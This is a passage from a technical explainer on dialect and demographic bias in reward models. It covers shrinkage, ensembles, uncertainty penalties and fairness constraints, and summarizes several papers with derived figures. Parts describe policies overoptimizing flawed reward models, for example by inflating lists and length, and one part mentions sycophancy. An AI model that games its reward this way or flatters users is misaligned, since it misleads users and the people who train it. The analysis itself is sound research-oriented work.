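So far, both dialects have had the same average quality. If their averages differ, the developer has to decide whether to shrink all scores toward one common mean or each group's scores toward that group's mean.

Shrinking scores toward group means gives better estimates of expected quality, and the Bayesian decision-makers in all these models do this. Suppose the base policy writes the mainstream dialect more fluently, so its mainstream answers are better by 0.2 on average, and the reliability is 0.5 for both dialects. When two answers have the same score, the mainstream one is better by 0.1 on average. Aigner and Cain argue that paying workers equally for equal scores in such a case would discriminate against the more productive group.

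In this example, using group means instead of a common mean increases the total quality gain from best-of-n by only about a quarter of 1%, even though mainstream answers win noticeably more often: 62% of the time instead of 56% at n = 16, and 72% instead of 61% at n = 1,024. As long as the difference between the groups is small, the quality benefit grows with the square of that difference, so a true difference of 0.4 would raise the benefit to about 1% (all figures derived).

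In a 2020 paper by Emelianov and colleagues, unequal noise mattered more than a real difference in grades between men and women, but only when the noise was very unequal. They treated the actual grades of about 385,000 students on an Indian entrance exam as true quality and added artificial noise. Men had higher average grades and more of the very high ones. When the noise was similar for men and women, selecting both at equal rates lowered the average quality of a small selected group by about 2% compared with ranking by noisy grades. When women's grades were much noisier, selecting at equal rates raised average quality by up to about 30%.

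The argument from equal treatment is that two answers with the same score, measured equally reliably, shouldn't rank differently because of their dialect. Aigner and Cain acknowledge that in the model with unequal means, Black workers earn less on average than white workers at every level of ability. They don't consider this economic discrimination, because pay still matches expected productivity. Phelps wrote that discrimination is "no less damaging to its victims for being statistical".

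Unfair scoring in hiring harms the applicants. A reward model scores answers, which aren't owed fair treatment themselves, so the argument for fairness has to rest on the harm to the people who read them. Some users who would like replies in African American Language would see fewer of them, even when those replies were as good as the mainstream ones chosen instead.

Shrinking scores toward a common mean can still treat equally good answers differently when the scores are less reliable for one group. With a prior mean of zero, an answer with a true quality of 3 has an average posterior mean of 2.4 in mainstream English and 1.5 in African American Language. Raw scores treat equally good answers equally on average, but they let more overrated answers win in the noisier group. A more reliable reward model would reduce both problems.

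### Group means learned from biased preferences

The case for group means assumes that the means are correct. Suppose answers in the two dialects are equally good on average, but the reward model has a mean shift of d = 0.2 against African American Language and a reliability of 0.5 in both dialects. Shrinking toward a common mean leaves d at 0.2. A developer who instead shrinks toward each dialect's average score would halve the differences between answers within each dialect but keep the full gap between the dialects. Because the spread within each dialect is half as large, d doubles to 0.4.

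| Shrinking toward | Mainstream share, n = 16 | Mainstream share, n = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| A common mean | 59% | 66% |
| Each dialect's average score | 67% | 79% |

In general, this method divides d by the reliability (derived), so it does the most damage where scores are least reliable. Empirical Bayes wouldn't detect the problem, because a gap between average scores looks the same whether it comes from quality or from bias. Emelianov and colleagues' formula for a Bayesian decision-maker avoids the problem by adding the bias back to each estimate before shrinking it, but this works only if the decision-maker knows the size of the bias.

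Phelps noted that an employer's beliefs about a group may come from experience with workers who were hired on worse terms, or from beliefs common in society. Aigner and Cain doubted that mistaken beliefs would last, since competitors who judged workers correctly would do better. Their argument depends on employers eventually learning how productive their workers are. A developer who checks answers only against preferences from the same labelers never gets comparable information about the quality of the answers.

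Selection can also make scoring errors harder to correct. Lang and Lehmann's review of theories of discrimination distinguishes models in which employers can observe productivity better in one group from models in which stereotypes are self-confirming. A reward model could move from the first situation toward the second if noisy scores make answers in African American Language rare in a chatbot's output and the developer collects new comparisons from that output. The next reward model would then have little data for reducing the noise or correcting the mean.

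Smith and Winkler use a hierarchical model, which estimates the prior along with the value of each option. Applied to groups, such a model can pull a group's estimated mean toward the common mean if the group has few scores. This protects a rarely sampled dialect from a low average that arose by chance. It doesn't protect against biased scores, because collecting more of them narrows the estimate around the wrong mean.

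## Reward model ensembles and uncertainty penalties

Shrinkage requires an estimate of how noisy each score is, which a single reward model can't supply. Developers can estimate this by training several reward models, called an ensemble, and measuring how much their scores disagree. Averaging the scores should reduce random error, and disagreement may indicate that a score is unreliable.

### Three ways to combine scores

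In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested three rules for combining the ensemble members' scores. The first takes the mean. The second takes the minimum, so a response scores well only if every member scores it highly. The third takes the mean and subtracts a multiple of the variance among members, which penalizes disagreement.

The rules can select different answers. Suppose five ensemble members give one answer scores of 3, 3, 3, 3 and −1, and all five give another answer a 2.

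| Rule | Disputed answer | Agreed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.2 | 2 |
| Minimum | −1 | 2 |
| Mean minus 0.5 × variance | 0.9 | 2 |

The mean favors the disputed answer. The other two rules are pessimistic, meaning they lower a score when it is uncertain.

A constant offset to all of a reward model's scores for a prompt is harmless when the model is used alone, but it can distort the minimum across an ensemble. If one member scores every response to a prompt ten points lower than the others do, the minimum is always that member's score. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) prevent this in *Helping or Herding?* by adding a small term to the training loss that keeps the sum of the two scores in each comparison close to zero. The mean doesn't need this correction because the averaged offset is the same for every response to the prompt.

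### Early evidence that ensembles help

Coste and colleagues trained five small reward models on the same data, labeled by a 7-billion-parameter gold model. The five models differed only in random seed, which set the starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the training data. The researchers also ran a version with 25% of the labels reversed to imitate disagreement among human labelers.

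With best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, the mean, minimum and variance-penalty rules all improved final quality over a single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The minimum and the variance penalty showed no overoptimization, but the mean still overoptimized when labels were noisy.

In reinforcement learning with PPO, the pessimistic rules reduced overoptimization on their own and prevented it when combined with a small KL penalty (a coefficient of 0.01). A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably lowered quality. With noisy labels, the variance among ensemble members grew about 2.5-fold when the policy was trained on their mean score, but only about 20% when it was trained on the penalized score. Optimizing the mean had evidently pushed the policy toward responses on which the members disagreed.

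This experiment was a favorable test for ensembles. The researchers reversed labels at random, so the labels contained no consistent prejudice for every member to learn. A dislike of one dialect shared by labelers would be a consistent error that every member could learn.

### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data and a more varied ensemble. They pretrained five language models with different seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times, giving 25 reward models for each task and model size. The 25 models had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data, but two models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of the same 16 responses was best.

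The extra variety helped. On a Reddit summarization task, the researchers measured how often a larger reward model scored best-of-n summaries higher than the starting policy's summaries.

| Reward model used for selection | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single model, on average | 85.3% |
| Mean of five with different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% |
| Mean of five with different pretraining seeds | 90% |

The mean usually roughly matched or beat the pessimistic rules, and the minimum generally did worse than the others. The larger reward model had learned from the same preference data, so it probably shared some of the smaller models' errors. Evaluation by a separate language model showed more overoptimization after reinforcement learning.

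Some errors persisted in every ensemble. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers contained lists. After reinforcement learning, the share was roughly 50% when the reward came from the ensemble, and also when it came from any one of three of the five members alone. Summaries doubled in length when models were trained for quality, but became shorter and contained fewer numbers when models were trained for factual accuracy. The members all rewarded the same features, so disagreement between them did not reveal these errors.

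Optimization moves a policy away from the data its reward models were trained on. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between preferred and rejected answers, but can be confidently wrong far from that data.

A dialect bias could survive in the same way. All the reward models that Mire and colleagues tested scored machine-translated African American Language lower, so their average would too. Using models with different pretraining might not help either, because Kumar and colleagues found that different language models developed similar identity biases when trained on the same Reddit data. Averaging is more promising when the models' biases differ. In the pronoun test described earlier, one reward model usually favored men and another favored women, so their average might have been closer to neutral if their scores were on similar scales.

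### How averaging changes a group error

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that if developers draw ensemble members independently from the same training process, the optimized policy's true quality approaches that of a policy optimized against the process's average score as the ensemble grows. The expected difference shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of members. The policy therefore approaches the best one available at that KL coefficient if the average score is correct, but one optimized for the bias if the average score is biased.

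The constant in the bound can grow exponentially as β falls, so the theorem guarantees little for a small ensemble under strong optimization pressure. But the theorem still distinguishes errors that averaging removes from errors that averaging leaves in place.

Suppose true quality and each member's random noise both have a variance of 1, and every member adds δ = 0.2 to the scores of answers in mainstream English. One member's scores have a standard deviation of √2, so the standardized shift d is 0.14. Averaging across members reduces the noise but not δ, so d rises toward 0.20. The table assumes independent noise between members and a base policy that writes half its answers in each dialect. All figures are derived.

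| Members | d | Gain in quality, n = 16 | Mainstream share, n = 16 | Mainstream share, n = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 1.25 | 56% | 61% |
| 5 | 0.18 | 1.61 | 58% | 64% |
| Unlimited | 0.20 | 1.77 | 59% | 66% |

The ensemble improves answers considerably but makes the dialect imbalance slightly worse. In reinforcement learning at a fixed β, averaging changes neither the expected gain in quality nor the effect of the shift on the log odds, but in this example it halves the KL divergence once it has removed all the noise. A developer who then lowers β until the divergence returns to its earlier level increases both the quality gain and the shift's effect on the log odds.

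In practice, the noise in ensemble members' scores is correlated. If the noise in any two members has a correlation of 0.5, averaging five members leaves 60% of a single member's noise variance, and adding more members cannot reduce it below 50%.

Averaging works much better on unequal noise. In the dialect example from the discussion of the optimizer's curse, the noise variance is 0.25 for mainstream English and 1 for African American Language, with no mean shift. With five ensemble members and independent noise, the choice of rule matters a great deal at n = 16 (derived).

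| Scores used for best-of-16 | Share of wins in African American Language |
|---|---|
| One reward model | 64% |
| Mean | 54% |
| Mean minus 0.5 × variance | 44% |
| Minimum | 35% |

At n = 1,024, averaging five reward models lowers that share from 92% to 66%. The pessimistic rules turn the advantage of noisy scores into a disadvantage. Ranking by the posterior means described under shrinkage maximizes average quality and would give African American Language 46% of wins at n = 16. The variance penalty comes close to that figure, but the minimum overcorrects.

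### A penalty set by the KL coefficient

Coste and colleagues chose the multiple of the variance by trial. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive one from the KL coefficient. They replace the single score with a distribution of possible scores for each response. An imaginary adversary may shift that distribution toward lower scores, but pays β for every nat of KL divergence from the original. The worst case the adversary can produce is

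adjusted score = −β × log(average of exp(−score/β))

where the average runs over the possible scores. If they follow a normal distribution, this becomes

adjusted score = mean − variance/(2β)

The other two rules are limiting cases of the general formula. As β grows, the penalty for changing the distribution becomes too large for the adversary to change it much, so the adjusted score approaches the mean. As β approaches zero, the score approaches the minimum.

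Hahami and colleagues note that the adversary could have its own coefficient instead of sharing β. Sharing β keeps the penalty consistent when someone rescales the scores. For example, doubling every score and β also doubles the penalty (derived). A fixed multiple of the variance does not scale this way, so a multiplier of 0.5 that works for one reward model may be far too strong for another.

The normal formula can fail under strong optimization pressure. For the disputed answer with scores of 3, 3, 3, 3 and −1, the two formulas give these results (derived).

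| β | General formula | Normal formula |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.06 | 2.07 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −10.6 |

At β = 0.1, the normal formula gives the answer a score far below the lowest score from any ensemble member. Hahami and colleagues warn of this problem, but still recommend the normal formula for small ensembles because the general one is sensitive to a single low score. Small ensembles also estimate variance poorly, with a typical error of about 71% for five members. The paper is purely theoretical, so it doesn't show whether this penalty works better than one tuned by experiment.

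### When the penalty cancels unequal noise

The penalty's effect on groups depends on what the uncertainty consists of. Suppose first that it is independent noise in each response's score, with a variance v that the developer knows. As derived earlier, this noise adds v/(2β²) to a group's log odds in KL-regularized training.

The penalty lowers the score by v/(2β). The log odds depend on scores divided by β, so the penalty removes v/(2β²) from them, exactly the amount the noise added. In the dialect example, each dialect's share of the answers then stays at half at every β. Average quality at a given β doesn't change, because both groups' answers improve equally. All of these results are derived.

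The cancellation depends on using the variance of the ensemble's average score. Disagreement among five members measures the noise in one member's score, but the noise in their average has only a fifth of that variance. Subtracting the full penalty from the average therefore overcorrects. In the dialect example at β = 0.5, it would leave African American Language with 23% of answers. Dividing the variance by the number of members restores the balance if the members' noise is independent.

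Combining the penalty with group-dependent shrinkage causes a similar problem. Shrinkage already lowers the noisier group's share, and subtracting a penalty for the remaining uncertainty doubles that group's loss in log odds (also derived).

Best-of-n has no β, and no fixed penalty can balance the groups at every n. In the dialect example, lowering the scores of answers in African American Language by about 0.4 points gives the groups equal shares at n = 16, but with the same penalty those answers would still win nearly 80% of the time at n = 1,024.

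### When the penalty creates a mean shift

Uncertainty can also be shared by all of a group's answers. If the training data contains few comparisons in African American Language, one ensemble member may score answers in that dialect half a point too high while another scores them half a point too low. Each member shifts all of these answers by the same amount, so the disagreement doesn't widen the spread of their average scores or give the dialect an advantage in selection. The penalty still lowers the dialect's scores, even though there is no advantage to cancel.

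With uncertainty variances of 0.1 for mainstream English and 0.3 for African American Language, and β = 0.5, the penalties are 0.1 and 0.3 points. Answers in African American Language therefore score 0.2 points lower than equally good answers in mainstream English, even if the ensemble members' average score was unbiased. Lowering β widens this gap and also increases the effect of each point. The derived shares below start from 50%.

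| β | Extra penalty on African American Language | Share of answers in African American Language |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 points | 48% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 points | 40% |
| 0.25 | 0.4 points | 17% |
| 0.1 | 1 point | less than 0.01% |

Halving β doubles the effect of an ordinary mean shift on the log odds but quadruples the effect of this one. A safeguard against unreliable scores could therefore remove a dialect from a chatbot's output just because the training data contained little of it.

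If the uncertainty comes from the user's prompt and is the same for every answer, the penalty lowers all the scores equally and does not change their ranking. The penalty causes harm when answers in a well-covered dialect compete with answers in a poorly covered one, because the latter are penalized more.

A developer can separate uncertainty about a dialect as a whole from independent noise by calculating each ensemble member's average score gap between dialects on the same prompts. Variation in that gap across members reflects uncertainty about the dialect as a whole. The disagreement that remains after subtracting each member's average for each dialect is closer to independent noise. A penalty based only on this remaining disagreement would avoid lowering a dialect's scores because members disagree about its average, but it wouldn't protect against an error in that average. The test works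 only if members disagree, so it can't reveal a bias that all of them share.

### Pessimistic selection without an ensemble

Running several large reward models is expensive, and newer methods seek the same protection with one. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, change how selection uses the scores. They first bound how far ordinary best-of-n can fall short of a better policy. On a quality scale from 0 to 1, leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound is

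shortfall ≤ C/n + √n × ε

where ε is the reward model's typical error on the base policy's responses. The quantity C measures how much more often the better policy produces its responses than the base policy does. More samples make it likelier that a good response is available, which shrinks C/n, but they also turn up more responses with large errors. With ε = 0.01, the second term is 0.04 at n = 16 and 0.32 at n = 1,024. Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which the shortfall really does grow this way.

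Huang and colleagues' alternative multiplies a response's base probability by an amount proportional to how far its score exceeds a threshold. A response 10 points above the threshold gets ten times the weight of a response 1 point above it. With the exponential weights of KL-regularized training at β = 1, it would get about 8,000 times the weight (derived). Huang and colleagues prove that, for a fixed setting of their method, the guarantee does not worsen as n increases. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, accuracy rose and then fell under best-of-n but leveled off under their method.

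Like soft best-of-n, this method doesn't separate better answers from biased ones. With normal scores and d = 0.2, a setting that raises the average score by 1.9 standard deviations gives the favored group 59% of answers (derived). Best-of-n gives nearly the same share for the same gain in score. But with this method, drawing more samples no longer increases the share.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, consider that method too conservative and instead penalize individual responses that look unusual. Their method, called caution, trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of ordinary responses from the base policy. When the network predicts a response's representation poorly, the response is probably unlike the training responses, so caution lowers its score. They trained the network on GSM8K responses and tested the method on GSM8K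 and two harder benchmarks. The table gives accuracy at n = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

The penalty helped on all three benchmarks, but on the two harder ones it worked best without the reward model. Part of the benefit probably came from formatting. In one example, the reward model ranked a wrong answer that didn't follow the required format first out of 1,000. In another, it ranked a short, correct and properly formatted answer 976th, and the penalty moved that answer to first.

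A preference for typical responses is useful when unusual ones are mostly mistakes, but it risks penalizing responses in a rare dialect. Yu and colleagues got their best results on GSM8K with 80% of the weight on the penalty and 20% on the reward score, after putting both on the same scale. At those weights, if dialect raises an answer's prediction error by 0.1 standard deviations, making it less typical, the answer loses as much as it would from a 0.4 standard deviation drop in reward score (derived). It is unknown whether dialect changes prediction error by that much.

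*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to GRPO, which compares each response's score with the average for responses to the same prompt. One unreliable score can distort that average. In the paper's example, four responses answer a request for a brief tip. A long, repetitive answer received an unreliable score of 20, which raised the average to 9. A good answer that scored 8 therefore fell below the average, and training discouraged it. The paper's reward model predicts a range for each score, and responses with wide ranges have less influence on training.

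Pan and colleagues use held-out data to adjust the ranges so that they contain the true reward at a chosen rate, such as 90%. This basic guarantee holds only on average. If African American Language makes up 2% of the data, coverage could be 90% overall but 91% for mainstream English and only 41% for African American Language (derived). Pan and colleagues also prove that coverage approaches the target for individual responses if the reward distribution is estimated accurately, which is hardest for a group with little data.

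### Caution before later training

Pessimism at one stage of training may also cause problems at the next. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model with DPO at three values of β, of which the largest was the most cautious. They then trained each version further on math problems against an ensemble of three reward models and compared the rise in score with the change in accuracy. Their measure of damage adds up the periods when the score improved relatively more than accuracy did.

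| DPO β | Damage during later training |
|---|---|
| 0.31 | 31.1 |
| 1.0 | 43.0 |
| 2.38 | 145.8 |

The most cautious starting model had the worst result, but the evidence is thin. Three values fall into increasing order by chance one time in six. The KL penalty in the later stage also grew with β, so the runs differed in more than their starting points. Sahoo and colleagues attribute the result to a loss of variety in the cautious model's responses, yet the three versions had almost identical variety before the later training. Their mathematics also implies that a larger β preserves more variety. The result justifies testing the whole sequence of training stages, but it isn't good evidence that caution is harmful.

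The experiments with ensembles and pessimistic methods described above measure average quality or accuracy on chat, summarization, math and reasoning tasks, and none reports results by demographic group. Both group effects derived in this section therefore remain untested, and it is unknown which is larger in practice.

### A bonus for uncertainty

Hiring research provides results by demographic group for the opposite policy, which rewards uncertainty instead of penalizing it. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, studied how a Fortune 500 firm chose applicants to interview for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. They compared human recruiters with two algorithms. One selected the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired if interviewed. The other added a bonus for uncertainty, so when two applicants had the same predicted chance,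 it ranked the one with the less certain prediction higher.

| Selection by | Black or Hispanic share of interviews | Interviewed applicants eventually hired |
|---|---|---|
| Human recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Prediction alone | 4.2% | 32% |
| Prediction with bonus | 24.3% | 27% |

Selecting applicants by prediction alone cut the Black and Hispanic share by more than half, while adding the bonus more than doubled it. According to MIT Sloan, the bonus can go to applicants with unusual education or work histories as well as those from rare demographic groups, so it doesn't have to be based on race. When Li and colleagues hid race, ethnicity and gender from the algorithm, it still selected more Black, Hispanic and female applicants than the recruiters had.

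The hiring rates are estimates. The firm never interviewed many of the applicants the algorithms chose, so Li and colleagues inferred their outcomes from interviewed applicants with similar résumés. Hiring decisions also reflect the firm's own judgment, which could be biased, though data on a small number of employees suggested that the algorithms' choices did not lower job performance.

Hahami and colleagues also derive an optimistic formula, mean + variance/(2β), which turns the penalty into an equal bonus. They get it by averaging over the possible scores instead of assuming an adversary. If β is 0.5 and the variance is 0.3 for answers in African American Language and 0.1 for the others, the formula would give the former a 0.2-point advantage and 60% of the output, compared with 40% under the penalty.

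The bonus for uncertainty makes sense in hiring because each interview produces an outcome that the algorithm uses to improve later predictions. A reward model usually stays fixed while a policy trains against it, so a bonus at that stage would reward answers with uncertain scores without reducing the uncertainty. It would also add to the advantage that answers with noisy scores already have.

A developer could instead use the uncertainty bonus to choose which answers to send to labelers, and apply any penalty only when choosing which answers to show users. Labelers would then see more answers in poorly covered dialects, and the next reward model's scores for those answers should be less uncertain. The new comparisons would correct a bias only if the labelers judged the answers fairly.

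## Correcting the group error itself

Averaging reward models leaves any bias they share in place, and a penalty for uncertainty can add a new one. Other methods target the group error directly, but they require a developer to know which responses or users belong to which group.

### The smallest penalty that stops amplification

Shapira and colleagues look for the smallest change to reinforcement learning that stops an attribute from becoming more common. Of all the policies that keep its share at or below the base policy's level, they find the one closest in KL divergence to the ideal policy without a correction. A developer can reach it by subtracting an amount λ from the score of every response that has the attribute:

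λ = max(0, β × log(m₁/m₀))

Here m₁ is the average of exp(score/β) over the base policy's responses with the attribute, and m₀ is the same average over its other responses. The penalty multiplies the probability of every response with the attribute by the same factor, so if the attribute is mainstream English, good answers in mainstream English keep their full advantage over bad ones.

For normally distributed scores, the formula simplifies (as a derivation) to

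λ = max(0, δ + (v₁ − v₀)/(2β))

where δ is the mean shift and v₁ and v₀ are the score variances with and without the attribute. With d = 0.2, a standard deviation of 1 and equal variances, λ is 0.2 at every β. Subtracting 0.2 from every mainstream answer keeps the mainstream share at 50%, compared with 71% at 10 nats without the penalty. The same subtraction works for best-of-n, because it makes the two groups' score distributions identical.

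Correcting for unequal noise requires a penalty, λ, that grows as β falls. In the earlier dialect example, where noisier scores favor African American Language, λ is 0.75 points at β = 0.5 and 3.75 points at β = 0.1.

The penalty preserves any imbalance in the base policy. If a chatbot writes in African American Language 1% of the time before optimization, a penalty that only stops the share of mainstream English from rising will not increase that 1%.

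The formula also can't distinguish a scoring error from a real difference in quality. If mainstream answers are better by 0.2 standard deviations and the scores are accurate, the penalty removes a deserved advantage, although this reduces the quality gain at 10 nats by less than 1% (derived). In the opposite case described earlier, where answers in African American Language are better but a bias hides this, the penalty is zero and the bias remains.

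Because λ differs from prompt to prompt, calculating it for each one takes a lot of compute, and the values may not generalize to new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore also derive a single penalty that keeps the average share across prompts from rising. This penalty can leave opposite stereotypes uncorrected, such as those in the earlier surgeon and nurse stories. With d = 0.2 in each direction, men make up 71% of the surgeons and 29% of the nurses at 10 nats, but the average is still 50%, so the single penalty is zero. Separate penalties on men would lower their share of surgeons to 50% but leave their share of nurses at 29%. Correcting both stereotypes requires allowing a negative λ, which turns the penalty into a bonus (all derived).

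Shapira and colleagues did not test the penalty in training. They cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy in best-of-n sampling by subtracting a measure of agreement from the score. That result supports the general approach, but it does not show that the approach works for demographic attributes or with the minimal penalty.

### Equal accuracy for different users

A developer can also constrain the reward model while training it. In *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) require the probability that the Bradley-Terry formula gives to the preferred answer to be similar, on average, across demographic groups. Training raises the weight on this requirement as long as the reward model violates it.

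They test three versions. Demographic parity compares the groups' overall averages. Equalized odds compares the averages separately for pairs the reward model ranks correctly and pairs it ranks incorrectly. The version they call counterfactual fairness compares groups among people who share another attribute that may legitimately matter, such as age. Despite its name, it doesn't test what happens when only the group in a prompt changes.

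All three versions need comparisons labeled by group. Choi and colleagues prove that the remaining violation is small if training goes well. But one term in their bound shrinks only with the square root of the number of comparisons from the smallest group, so it is ten times larger with a hundredth as many.

Equal accuracy across users does not remove a mean shift among competing responses. Suppose two groups of users each compare mainstream answers with answers in African American Language, and in both groups the mainstream answer is better half the time. A shift of 0.2 toward mainstream English makes the reward model more accurate on the pairs where the mainstream answer is better and less accurate on the rest, and these effects are the same for both groups. The reward model satisfies all three conditions, but optimization still makes mainstream answers more common (derived).

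Grouping the pairs by the dialect of the preferred answer would expose this shift, because accuracy would be higher when the mainstream answer was preferred. But this works only if the labels are fair. A reward model that reproduced every choice of biased labelers would be 100% accurate on both groups, so the constraint would not correct anything.

Choi and colleagues also state a theorem that, for the same β, a policy trained on the constrained reward model is at least as fair as one trained on an ordinary reward model, apart from a small error. The proof assumes that a smaller fairness violation in the reward model always produces a smaller one in the policy, which is not true in general.

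As a counterexample, suppose each prompt has two answers that the base policy is equally likely to give. For one group of users, the preferred answer always scores 1 point higher than the other, so its probability under the Bradley-Terry formula is 73%. For another group, the preferred answer scores 10 points higher on half the prompts and 0.15 lower on the rest, which also averages 73%. This reward model satisfies demographic parity. But at β = 0.1, the ideal policy gives the first group its preferred answer almost 100% of the time and the second group only 59% of the time. If the preferred answer scored 0.5 higher instead of 0.15 lower, the reward model would violate parity by 8 percentage points, but both groups would get their preferred answers more than 99% of the time.

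A second result limits how much less fair a policy can become during optimization. The group difference can grow by at most √(2 × KL). This bound reaches 1, or 100 percentage points, at a KL of 0.5 nats, so it sets no useful limit at the 10 nats typical of reinforcement learning.

The experiments used PRISM, the dataset of ratings from people around the world, and three small language models. Choi and colleagues tested bias on BBQ, which includes ambiguous questions whose correct answer is "unknown". The constrained reward models scored the possible answers, and the answer with the highest score counted as the response.

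| Language model | Bias on ambiguous questions, original model | With demographic parity | With equalized odds | With counterfactual fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 14.7 | 6.8 | 13.0 | 10.6 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 11.9 | 9.2 | 10.9 | 9.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 11.4 | 9.1 | 10.9 | 8.0 |

Bias fell in every case, and accuracy on these questions fell by at most 1.3 percentage points. But the comparison is with the original language models, not with ordinary reward models trained on the same data, so some of the improvement may come from training on PRISM rather than from the constraints. A separate test, predicting employment from census data, did include an unconstrained baseline, and the demographic parity constraint cut the gap between groups from 0.037 to 0.007 without lowering accuracy.

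Choi and colleagues also used the reward models to pick the best of ten responses to prompts that mention demographic groups. Toxicity was 54% to 81% lower than in unselected responses for Gemma, but less than 10% lower for the other two models. These figures measure overall toxicity rather than differences between groups. Neither this test nor the BBQ test involved training a policy with reinforcement learning, so they don't test the theorem directly.

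### Equal scores for competing answers

Besides auditing reward models, Li and colleagues proposed a way to correct them. They took pairs of competing answers to controversial questions, written from the perspectives of different groups, and fine-tuned the reward model to score both answers in each pair equally. The training loss combines the average squared difference between the paired scores with a penalty for changing the model's weights. The penalty is necessary because a model that gave every answer the same score would reduce the difference to zero.

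| Reward model | Average difference in agreement between groups | Mean squared score difference | RewardBench chat | RewardBench reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, original | 5.9 points | 0.534 | 94.4 | 76.4 |
| Gemma 2B, fine-tuned | 3.4 points | 0.078 | 88.8 | 71.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, original | 5.5 points | 2.671 | 91.6 | 94.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, fine-tuned | 3.1 points | 0.447 | 81.8 | 86.1 |

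The large fall in squared score differences is only weak evidence that bias decreased, because dividing every score by about 2.5 would produce a similar fall without changing the order of any answers or the standardized shift d (derived).

The agreement figures are better evidence because they depend only on the order of the scores. Differences in agreement between groups shrank by more than 40%. Part of that reduction came from lower agreement with groups that the original reward models had matched well, and overall agreement fell modestly. Li and colleagues also tried several weights for the two parts of the loss and reported the version that did best on the test data, so the optimizer's curse probably inflates the improvement.

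The loss in general ability may come from the choice of pairs. The average squared difference in score within pairs equals the square of the average gap plus the variance of the gaps. For independent answers with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean shift of 0.2, the shift contributes only 2% of the total. Almost all the training pressure therefore falls on other differences between answers, including real differences in quality. With matched copies whose scores have a correlation of 0.99, the shift would contribute two thirds (both figures are derived). A developer who wants to remove a dialect bias should therefore use pairs with the same content, or penalize only the average gap.

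Li and colleagues evaluated only the reward models and did not optimize a policy against them.

### Comparing paired users during reinforcement learning

Demir and colleagues modified reinforcement learning rather than the reward model. They compared ordinary training with four modified methods, using the paired prompts described earlier, which differ only in the user's race or gender and call for the same answer.

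| Method | What it equalizes | Common remaining problem in written answers |
|---|---|---|
| Response matching | The probabilities of each next token under the two prompts | Answers begin alike, then drift apart |
| Reward symmetrization | The credit for a response, by averaging its scores under both prompts | Whole paragraphs of unrequested comments about race or gender |
| Reward expectation matching | The average scores of the answers to the two prompts | Different advice, or a focus on identity for one group |
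| Transformed reward expectation matching | The average scores of both sets of answers under the same prompt | Unrequested comments and disclaimers |

Response matching did well on multiple-choice and yes-or-no tests but much worse on written answers. After this training, one model described a male change management executive's role in terms of strategy, risk and performance. For a female executive, it added gender expertise and inclusion as core duties.

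The last two methods differ in how they handle prompt-wide offsets. Reward expectation matching treats the 0.24-point offset in favor of White and male users' prompts as a real difference between answers. To close the gap, the model would have to write answers for White or male users that score 0.24 points lower than the other group's when both are scored under the same prompt (derived).

The transformed version avoids this problem. As in the earlier test of the trained models, it swaps words such as "he" and "she" in one user's answers, then scores both users' answers under the other user's prompt. Any offset cancels because both sets share a prompt. It then repeats the comparison under the first user's prompt.

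When one set scores higher on average, training reduces the reward for the better answers in that set and increases it for the better answers in the other. The gap can therefore close partly because one group's answers improve less than they otherwise would. On prompts that mentioned no group, scores were similar across all the methods, including ordinary training, so the corrections did not seem to reduce general helpfulness as measured by the reward model. Doubling the strength of the correction further reduced bias in yes-or-no decisions, but also lowered general scores and the ratings of written answers.

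Three language models rated the written answers, giving the transformed version the highest ratings and ordinary training the lowest. Their agreement beyond chance was only fair (0.26, where 1 is perfect agreement). They were also shown one answer at a time and had to estimate how the model would have answered the other user.

The modified methods slowed the growth of bias but did not stop it, and the result for reward symmetrization helps narrow down the cause. Reward symmetrization gives a response and its word-swapped copy the same score under their respective prompts. In the ideal solution, the two users' answers would then differ only as much as they did before optimization (derived). Any further growth must come from something other than a preference for one version over the other, such as chance differences in training samples or the more general use of prompt details suggested earlier.

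The word swap works for explicit terms such as "Black" and "she", but doesn't change names or indirect cues. Extending it to dialect would require translating every sampled answer during training, and a reward model might then react to awkward translations rather than to the dialect.

### Removing a direction from the reward model

A reward model converts a prompt and response into a long list of numbers, its internal representation, before calculating a score. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) correct biases by editing this representation. They average the representations of texts with some feature, such as long answers, and separately average those of otherwise similar texts without it. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, and they remove the part of every representation that lies along that direction. This requires access to the reward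 model's internals and typically a few hundred contrasting examples, but no retraining.

If the final layer is linear, as is common, the edit amounts to a penalty proportional to how strongly the representation shows the feature, and it makes the average score gap exactly zero on the texts used to find the direction. Both results are derived. The edit would therefore remove a mean shift on similar texts, but not unequal noise. It also removes any useful information that lies along the same direction.

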